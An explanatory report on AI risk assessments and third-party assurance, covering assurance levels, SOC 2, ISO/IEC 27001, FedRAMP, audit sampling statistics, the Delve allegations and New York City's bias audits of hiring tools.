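# Mandatory AI risk assessments and third-party AI assurance

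## What AI risk assessments and third-party assurance are

An AI risk assessment is a documented analysis of the harms an AI system could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what the company responsible is doing about them. That company usually writes the assessment itself. In third-party assurance, a body independent of the company gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and issues a conclusion that others can rely on. Assurance is much older than AI, and in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Casovan and Güçlütürk trace the AI version to accounting and product safety.

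Governments have started to write AI risk assessments and third-party assurance into law. Some statutes require only that a company assess its own systems, while a few also require an outside body to check the company's work. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates in the United States want independent assessment.

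Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found people using "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *AI assessments*, a policy paper from EY, an accounting firm that sells such services, notes that "audit" in AI sometimes covers any outside evaluation, including investigative journalism. This confusion matters in practice because a contract for "red-teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, could buy two different kinds of test. As Bogen points out, a company that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers with free rein, while a company that wants to know whether one safeguard works may do better with specialists and an agreed definition of failure.

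Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant, and an employer interviews only those above a certain score. The software company is the system's provider, and the employer is its deployer.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, classifies checks by who performs them. A software company that tests its own tool for bias is doing a first-party check. An employer that tests the tool before buying it is doing a second-party check, because it has an interest in the tool as a user. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the company and has no interest in the tool as a user.

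ISO/IEC counts an internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant runs it, as long as the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law are second parties because they represent users.

Assessors also differ in how independent they are. Bogen judges this by who decides which systems an assessor may examine and which questions they may ask, and by whether anyone else sees the findings. A company's own staff have little independence by these measures, but they have the best access and leave a paper trail that others can examine later. A reasonably disinterested outsider can give people confidence that the company has made reasonable efforts. Bogen thinks that uncovering the relevant risks and creating outside pressure to address them requires an investigator whom the company cannot constrain at all.

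Independent assessments often start from the company's own assessment, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) adds that the internal assessment could be one of the main things the independent assessor verifies, if the company shares it.

Outside assessors sometimes lend a developer expertise or capacity for its own testing, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "supplementation". This may improve the testing considerably, but it is less of a check on the developer's safety claims. Where the developer controls the work, ISO/IEC's rule would make it first-party.

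### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants give the most exact account of what assurance involves. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It requires each engagement to have an assessor, a subject, criteria, evidence, a written conclusion and intended users.

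For the hiring tool, the intended users might be employers thinking of buying it. The software company can be one of the intended users but not the only one, so a confidential report written only for the company does not meet the definition.

The subject of an assessment needs to be defined precisely, because "the tool" could mean the current version of the scoring model, the company's procedure for releasing new versions, or an employer's whole hiring process. An assessor could approve any one of these and learn little about the other two.

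Criteria are the benchmarks used in an assessment. The IAASB wants them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different assessors would reach similar results. "The tool should be fair" is too vague to qualify, but "women must pass the screen at no less than 80% of the rate for men" could. The same quality can have more than one suitable criterion. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and the two measures could give different answers for the same business.

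The IAASB warns that gathering more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside, and watching a procedure being carried out is better than asking staff whether it works.

Assurance differs from some similar services because it includes a conclusion. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the procedures, and the accountant reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. By the same logic, a laboratory that runs a bias calculation chosen by its client and reports only the results has not provided assurance. The results may be very useful, but the reader has to decide what they mean.

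In an "attestation" engagement, the company measures itself and the assessor judges whether its account is free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on it. In a "direct" engagement, the assessor does the measuring. Reviewing a company's risk assessment is attestation work, while running one's own tests on its model is closer to direct work and requires much more technical skill.

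### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, which differ in how sure the assessor is of the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states a positive opinion. The IAASB's model wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

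Limited and reasonable assurance differ only in how much work the assessor does and how much confidence that work provides. Both use the same definition of a material error and the same requirements for the subject and the criteria. An assessor may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they cannot find enough evidence.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assessors test samples, company controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process also covers only the period that the assessor examined. This limit matters more in AI than in bookkeeping. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers change their systems so often that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

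Brundage and colleagues adapt the levels to companies that build the most capable AI models, and propose four:

| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of outside testing, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment |
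| 2, moderate | Months of work, with staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

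They equate level 2 with the accountants' reasonable assurance and concede that level 1 would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. They estimate that a level 1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 engagement $1 million or more, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so an assessor can do honest work at the available levels and still be fooled by a company that sets out to deceive. Many people assume that an audit rules out fraud, and auditors call the difference between that belief and their actual task the "expectations gap".

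### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

An audit is a systematic check of a company, process or system against criteria set beforehand. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system does, such as a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with scores) or an adversarial test. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for measuring organisations, which makes the two terms harder to tell apart. Feeding the hiring tool 10,000 applications and comparing the scores of men and women is an evaluation, which needs no pass mark. Checking whether the software company ran that test before every release, as its policy requires, is an audit. An audit can include evaluations, and AI audits often should.

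Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. When a company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Neither is a legal guarantee. Accreditation is confirmation by an authoritative body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial.

When the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* appeared in 2025, UKAS, the national accreditation service, was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Under such a scheme, UKAS vouches for the certifier and the certifier vouches for the software company's management system, but none of them has necessarily tested the hiring tool on applicants.

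### Four things an assessor can verify

Words like "audit" and "certified" therefore reveal little until one knows what the assessor looked at. There are four main possibilities.

The least demanding kind of assessment checks that documents exist. A software company says that it has a risk assessment, a policy on bias testing and a named person in charge. The assessor checks that the documents are current and cover the required topics. This is cheap, and two assessors will rarely disagree, but a company could pass even if none of its engineers has read the risk assessment.

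Next, the assessor can verify that controls operate. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to keep a risk within bounds. Suppose the policy requires every new version of the tool to be tested for bias before release. The assessor picks a sample of the past year's releases and checks whether each has a test record dated before it. Cloud and software companies already buy a lot of this checking. The most familiar example is the SOC 2 report, which auditors write about a company's security and related controls. Such checking can show that the company does what it says, but not whether the bias test is any good.

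An assessor may also test whether the system behaves as claimed. Suppose a software company claims that its hiring system gives equally qualified men and women equal scores. The assessor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or calculate pass rates from real hiring data. This requires access to the system and a test that measures the right thing, which the Center for Democracy & Technology calls "notoriously difficult" to construct. The result also depends on how the system is used. If an employer raises the cut-off score, the share of women who pass may change even though the software has not. A company can also make its claims easy to meet by keeping them narrow.

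The last possibility is that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tool might pass its tests for sex bias but still mark down people with gaps in their work history, some of whom were ill. If the company has reduced this problem but cannot remove it, measurement can't settle whether what remains is tolerable, given what the employer gains and what the rejected applicants lose. Someone has to set a threshold, and if the law or a standard does not, the assessor must either use the company's own or decide personally. The evidence is also weaker, because the question concerns future harm. Safety engineers address such questions with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to verify safety cases. Of the four possibilities, this is probably the one people have in mind when they hear that an AI system has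 been audited.

The four are not cumulative levels, each including the ones below it. A tool can behave well without any documentation. It can also pass a bias test in March and fail in April after an update, and evidence about release controls is a better guide to the April result than the March score is. Other schemes make similar distinctions. *AI assessments* divides the field into governance, conformity and performance assessments. Roughly, governance covers documents and controls, performance covers behaviour, and conformity covers the requirements of the relevant law. It has no separate category for acceptable risk. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric that rates both how well a team followed good process and how good the resulting system is.

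### Three claims about the trend

Many people expect this field to grow. That expectation combines three claims, and any one of them could turn out true even if the others turn out false.

One claim is that the law will require more risk assessments. Readers can settle this by checking the statutes to see which duties are in force, whom they cover, and which ones legislators have delayed or repealed.

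Another prediction is that outsiders will check more of those assessments. The audit duty Illinois has placed on developers of the most capable models is an important case, but besides the wording of the law, it matters who chooses and pays the auditor and whether any audits have been completed. Market forecasts are weak evidence of more outside checking. The UK government valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. But independent assurance firms make up a relatively small part of that market, so it could grow many times over without much more third-party checking.

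The remaining claim is that the result will resemble the assurance cloud providers already buy. In that model, a private auditor checks a company's controls against a common standard, and many customers accept the same report. AI assurance would need shared criteria for assessors and reports that customers trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance still fragmented and largely ad hoc. The resemblance also depends on what AI assessors verify. Cloud assurance is a close model if lawmakers and customers mostly want proof that controls operate. If they want to know how a system behaves, or whether its remaining risk is acceptable, assessors will have to do more than check controls.

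## Assurance for software and cloud services: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

The software company with the hiring tool stores thousands of job applications, and employers will want proof that it keeps this data safe. It could offer several kinds. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a company's controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies check companies against it. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's scheme for checking cloud services before federal agencies use them.

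### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The benchmark is its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Security means protection against unauthorised access and damage. Availability means customers can reach and use the system. Processing integrity means the system handles data completely, accurately and on time. Confidentiality covers any information the company has agreed to restrict, such as trade secrets, while privacy covers only personal information. The company chooses which of the five categories the report will address. A set of common criteria applies to all five and is enough for a report on security alone.

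Management begins by writing a description of the system and making a formal assertion about it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, which AICPA publishes, the assertion covers whether the description is fair, whether the controls are suitably designed and, in some engagements, whether they worked.

An independent accountant then examines these statements, which makes SOC 2 an attestation engagement. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki says that state laws reserve this work for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) and that it provides a level of assurance on a par with a financial audit. Pawlicki also objects to the phrase "SOC 2 certified", because the examinations behind two companies' SOC 2 reports may have covered quite different things.

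The reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the description and on the design of the controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. If the software company introduced a rule that managers must review everyone's access rights each quarter, it could get a Type 1 report covering that rule before anyone had carried out a review.

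Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report for XYZ Company* (2026), a template from a compliance firm, follows the usual order: the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, a long description of the system, and the criteria, controls and tests. The opinion is "unqualified" if the auditor has no material objection and "qualified" if there is a material problem with part of the system. An "adverse" opinion means the problems are pervasive. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

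The last part of the report also lists exceptions, the individual tests that a control failed. One entry might describe a control requiring IT staff to close accounts within one day of departure, an inspection of 25 leavers' accounts, and the finding that one account stayed open for nine days. The auditor may decide that other controls made up for this lapse and still issue an unqualified opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion would not learn of the lapse.

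The full SOC 2 report is restricted mainly to customers and business partners who know enough about the system to understand it. Everyone else can read the SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but not the detailed tests.

### What a clean sample can show

Auditors rarely check every instance of a control. Suppose 200 people left the software company last year. The auditor picks 25 of them at random, looks up their accounts and finds that none still has access. This suggests that the control works, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the auditor didn't check the other 175.

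If a share *p* of all the leavers kept their access, the chance that one leaver picked at random has none is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* leavers in a row have none is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean sample, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

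*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When 25 samples show no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%. The true rate may well be zero, but the auditor cannot rule out that one in nine former employees still has a working login.

| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The formula assumes a very large pool of leavers. For a pool of only 200, an exact calculation gives a slightly smaller bound of 21 people, or 10.5%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the control. A few late reviews of a policy document do little harm, but a thief can get in through a single open account.

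All of this assumes random sampling from a complete list. The formula does not apply if the company chooses the 25 names itself. If the personnel department's list leaves out contractors, the result covers only employees. The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. An auditor who checks only the main login system will miss someone who has left but still knows the password to a separate database.

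### What SOC 2 leaves unverified

The level of security a SOC 2 auditor requires varies from company to company. Many of the criteria require controls sufficient "to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives come from the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements of its system. The availability category, for example, sets no minimum level of performance. A company that promises 95% uptime and one that promises 99.99% can both get an unqualified opinion, although the first may be down for 18 days a year and the second for less than an hour.

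Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics that good controls tend to have. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes how AICPA revised these in 2022 to cover, among other things, cutting off remote employees' access as soon as they leave. AICPA does not require the company or the auditor to assess every point, and management may adapt them to its circumstances.

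A report may also exclude suppliers, such as a large cloud provider that rents servers to the software company. A careful employer would then have to read the provider's SOC 2 report too. Other controls are the customer's responsibility. For example, the software company cannot know that a recruiter has left unless the employer tells it.

None of this work would normally assess whether the hiring tool is fair. An auditor examining processing integrity might check that the system scored every application and that nobody altered the scores. The auditor would consider whether the scores disadvantage women only if the company had made some commitment about it, and even then would mainly examine the controls the company uses to meet that commitment.

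In October 2026, AICPA published a draft update to the SOC 2 criteria that adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, prompt manipulation and automated decision-making (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. AICPA is also revising the criteria for management's description of the system (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). These changes would prompt auditors to ask about AI, but if points of focus remain optional, a SOC 2 report on an AI company still won't guarantee that anyone checked a particular AI risk.

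### How contracts spread SOC 2

SOC reports date only from 2011. No general law requires software companies to have one, and the demand came from customers. A company with 500 business customers could let each send its own security team, or it could pay one auditor and give all 500 the same report. This also saves the customers money, since most could not afford to inspect every supplier thoroughly.

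Customers then began to require the report in their contracts. KPMG, an accounting firm that performs these examinations, notes in *Beyond Compliance* that some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a provider. A supplier without one may lose the sale even if no law requires it. The demand also extends to the supplier's own vendors, because the trust services criteria cover how a company manages vendor risk. The easiest way for a software company to satisfy its auditor on this may be to ask its vendors for their SOC 2 reports.

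Contracts made SOC 2 common, but they also gave some companies a reason to care more about having the report than about the audit behind it. A buyer's purchasing department may only need to record that a report exists, so a supplier in a hurry to close the sale has little reason to pay for a slow, thorough audit when a quick one will do.

### Template reports and the Delve allegations

Dozens of technology vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2. Many are useful because they can pull records from a company's systems automatically, which saves the company from sending the auditor dozens of screenshots. But the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and pass clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman,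 says of one kind of report, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". Rushed auditors may also rely on asking staff whether controls work instead of testing the controls.

O'Brien and the other critics in that article compete with the high-volume firms and have an interest in defending their fees. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. Even so, an accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a conflict of interest, because it has a lot to lose by disappointing that vendor's customers. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns auditors about terms that give a tool provider control over their judgment, their finances or their access to evidence.

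Sometimes a supplier's "SOC 2" involves no auditor. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes one that the audit firm read with a client. The supplier had compiled the document itself, with a system description, a list of controls and an assertion by management, but no accountant's opinion.

The most serious public accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sold AI software to help companies pass SOC 2 and similar checks. In March 2026 the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then rubber-stamped. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates, and that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. *Delve, AI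 start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped the firm, which had been valued at $300 million.

According to a chronology from Infinity Compliance, Delve said on 3 April that its internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. The next day its chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits with a new network of auditors. The apology was not an admission of fabrication, and the central allegation still rests on an anonymous source.

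Delve's defence raises a market-wide question about how similar two honest reports can be. Shared headings and legal wording are harmless, but AICPA objects to identical substance. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, it explains that an engagement falls short of professional standards if the auditor has not designed it around the client's own risks. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across different clients suggest that the auditor has not done so.

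Peer review is the profession's main way of catching this. Every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), another accounting firm inspects a sample of a firm's work. A reviewer who opens only one SOC 2 file could easily miss the problem, because a template looks normal until it is compared with another copy. AICPA's guidance of May 2026 tells reviewers who see signs of elevated risk to compare several engagements, often about five. AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early in the process from 1 June. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a blog post from a security vendor, points out that a new firm can still issue reports before anyone has reviewed its work.

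It is hard to tell how much even a properly conducted examination improves security. Comparing breaches at companies with and without a SOC 2 report could mislead in either direction. Customers press hardest for reports from suppliers that hold sensitive data, which are also attractive targets, so SOC 2 could look less effective than it is. Careful companies may be more willing to undergo an examination, which would make it look more effective. Researchers would also struggle to separate thorough reports from templates, since the reports are confidential. The case for SOC 2 therefore rests mostly on the plausible idea that companies maintain controls better when they expect someone to test them.

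### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is more common than SOC 2 in much of the world outside North America. It sets requirements for an information security management system, the policies, people and routines through which a company finds and handles security risks. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to deal with them. It must then compare its choices with a reference list of controls (93 in the 2022 edition) and explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. The standard also requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management.

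Independent certification bodies, not the International Organization for Standardization itself, certify companies. National services such as UKAS accredit some of these bodies. The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, inspects records and looks for evidence that the system works in practice. A serious failure to meet a requirement, called a major nonconformity, blocks certification until the company has fixed it. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs an acceptable plan to fix it.

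A certificate normally lasts three years, after which the company needs a full recertification audit to keep it. In each year between full audits, the certification body carries out at least one surveillance audit, which is shorter and covers only part of the management system. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system has stopped working.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can run to a hundred pages, while an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is often a single page. The certificate is easy to publish, but it gives only the company's name, the scope and the dates, not the tests or their results. The scope needs close reading, because a company can certify the data centre where it stores job applications and leave out the office where engineers write the software that scores them.

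The standard also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The auditor checks that the company has such criteria, applies them consistently and has someone approve whatever risk remains. A company that accepts large risks can therefore earn the same certificate as a cautious one, if it manages those risks in an orderly way. ISO/IEC 42001, the newer standard for managing AI, follows the same structure.

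Accreditation of certifiers is a safeguard, but it is optional in most markets. An unaccredited certifier can still issue certificates, and a customer who doesn't look for the accreditation mark may not notice the difference.

### FedRAMP and government authorisation

Under FedRAMP, the federal agency buying a cloud service makes the final decision on whether it is secure enough to use. The US government set up the programme in 2011 so that agencies could reuse each other's security reviews of cloud services, and Congress put it into statute in 2022. Cloud companies have no general duty to take part, but they usually need to if they want to sell to federal agencies.

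FedRAMP's traditional route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The provider and agency first classify the service as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a breach could do. The provider then documents how it meets every control in the matching set, which contains 323 controls for a moderate service. An accredited assessor examines the evidence, scans for vulnerabilities, tries to break in and reports the weaknesses that remain.

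An agency official reads this material and, if the remaining risk is acceptable, signs an authorisation to operate. Other agencies can reuse the evidence but must make their own decisions, because a service that is safe enough for a public website may not be safe enough for medical records. Under SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, the company largely decides how much risk is tolerable.

Authorisation starts a phase called continuous monitoring, although the checks in the traditional Rev5 process are mostly periodic. The provider scans for vulnerabilities every month and sends agencies an updated list of unresolved weaknesses, with a date for fixing each one. An assessor tests some of the controls again every year.

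The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) says it moved nearly all its staff onto a backlog of applications and told its final reviewers to stop "trying to eliminate all risk" and focus on giving agencies the information they needed. It then began work on a replacement for what it called "onerous paperwork-based traditional review".

Under this replacement, FedRAMP 20x, the provider no longer writes an account of every control. It shows instead that it meets a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, which state the security outcomes a service should achieve, such as logins that resist phishing. Where possible, the provider proves these with automated checks that produce machine-readable results. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) predicts that this will give assessors a simpler framework and let agencies review services faster.

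FedRAMP tested the idea in two pilots. The first, for low-impact services, dropped the requirement for an agency sponsor and offered successful providers a 12-month authorisation. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025. FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them during the pilot and attributes the shortfall to unexpected demand. The second pilot covered moderate-impact services and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). The first of these services received authorisation in March 2026. The pilots show that the method is workable for volunteers, many of them keen on automation, but not yet that it catches more weaknesses than Rev5.

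The government has adopted it anyway. *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026), from Knox Systems, a company that sells FedRAMP services, gives 24 June as the date of the final Consolidated Rules for 2026 and 1 January 2027 as the start of mandatory adoption. It reports 56 indicators for low-impact services and 61 for moderate-impact ones. Rev5 remains in place for now. According to Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), the new rulebook covers both Rev5 and 20x and sets the terms for moving between them.

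The assessor's job is changing too. *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, by the consultancy Elevate, reports that 20x assessors no longer give a pass-or-fail verdict, but verify the provider's evidence and leave the judgment to agencies. Under the new rules, FedRAMP wants assessors to summarise what they examined, what worked, what failed and what remains in dispute. The provider includes these summaries in its own documents, and the assessor must confirm that the provider has not changed their meaning. Elevate's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* notes that the new labels, Classes A to D, describe the scope and depth of the assessment material, and that a service in a higher class is not necessarily more secure.

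Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a FedRAMP proposal to accept a SOC 2 Type 2 report as part of the evidence for a temporary, entry-level validation. The provider would have to hand over the full materials and map them to some of the Key Security Indicators. This would spare companies some duplicate work, but any weakness in the SOC 2 examination could affect a government decision.

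Automation could also remove the sampling problem. A program can check the accounts of all 200 former employees every hour, whereas an auditor might check 25 once a year. The assessor then has to find out whether the program works. A program that checks only the main login system, for example, can show a perfect record while a former employee's database password still works. FedRAMP therefore has 20x assessors examine the provider's validation systems as well as the indicators.

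## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Such an audit can show whether a tool turns down women more often than men, which a SOC 2 report would not. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is still in force, unlike the impact assessments that Colorado enacted and later repealed, and researchers and state auditors have examined how it works in practice.

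### Which tools and employers the law covers

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendor that built the tool. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs attached to one, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, but searching a database of CVs for people to invite does not, because those people have not applied.

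To be covered by the law, a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that other evidence supported.

An employer that interviews only applicants above a certain score clearly falls under the law. Another employer that uses the same software, but gives the score no more weight than a recruiter's reading of the application, may not need an audit. As Wright and colleagues point out, an applicant could be scored by the same tool at both companies but protected by the law at only one.

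### How the impact ratio works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped develop or distribute the tool. Auditors do not need the city's approval, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays them.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share of each group that gets through, and then compares the groups:

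impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the tool selects 80 of 200 applicants in one group (40%) and 30 of 100 in another (30%). The second group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the first group's, or 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75. The auditor repeats this calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two, such as Black women.

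US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.75 is just below that threshold, and two more successful applicants in the second group would have raised it to 0.8. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about 9% of the time in samples of this size. With ten times as many applicants, the same ratio would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

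Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor does not have to reach any conclusion either. Under the accountants' definitions, the required calculations are therefore closer to an agreed-upon procedure than to assurance, despite the name "bias audit".

The ratio also does not show whether the applicants in the two groups were equally qualified, so a fair tool could produce 0.75 and an unfair one could produce 1. The law does not require figures for age, disability or pregnancy, and it lets auditors skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in the sample collected by Wright and colleagues omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

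An audit can also miss disparities in tools that give scores, because the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at that cut-off is 0.33.

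### What employers must publish

Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the rates and ratios for each group. The city keeps no central register of these summaries.

An employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, telling them that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation. But the employer has to offer another way of applying only where some other law requires it, so for many people the only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply.

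### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of them companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

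| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no public audit for about 95% of employers, but the study doesn't show how many of those employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may also have hidden the audit, never commissioned one, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. Compliance among the 267 employers with open jobs could have been 100% if only 14 used covered tools, or about 10% if half did.

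The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, if trained students struggled to find these documents, few ordinary applicants are likely to read them.

### What the audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every public audit that its team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, could find up to early November 2024. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

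In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all involved race, or race and sex together; none came from comparing men with women overall. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits, and because the second study covers a longer period and more tools.

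Missing data makes even favorable impact ratios uncertain. About 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the city does not let auditors guess it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect by assuming that all *x* applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to be in that group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the example above, if 20 more people did not give their race and all belonged to the second group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 41.7%, and its impact ratio from 0.63 to 1.04.

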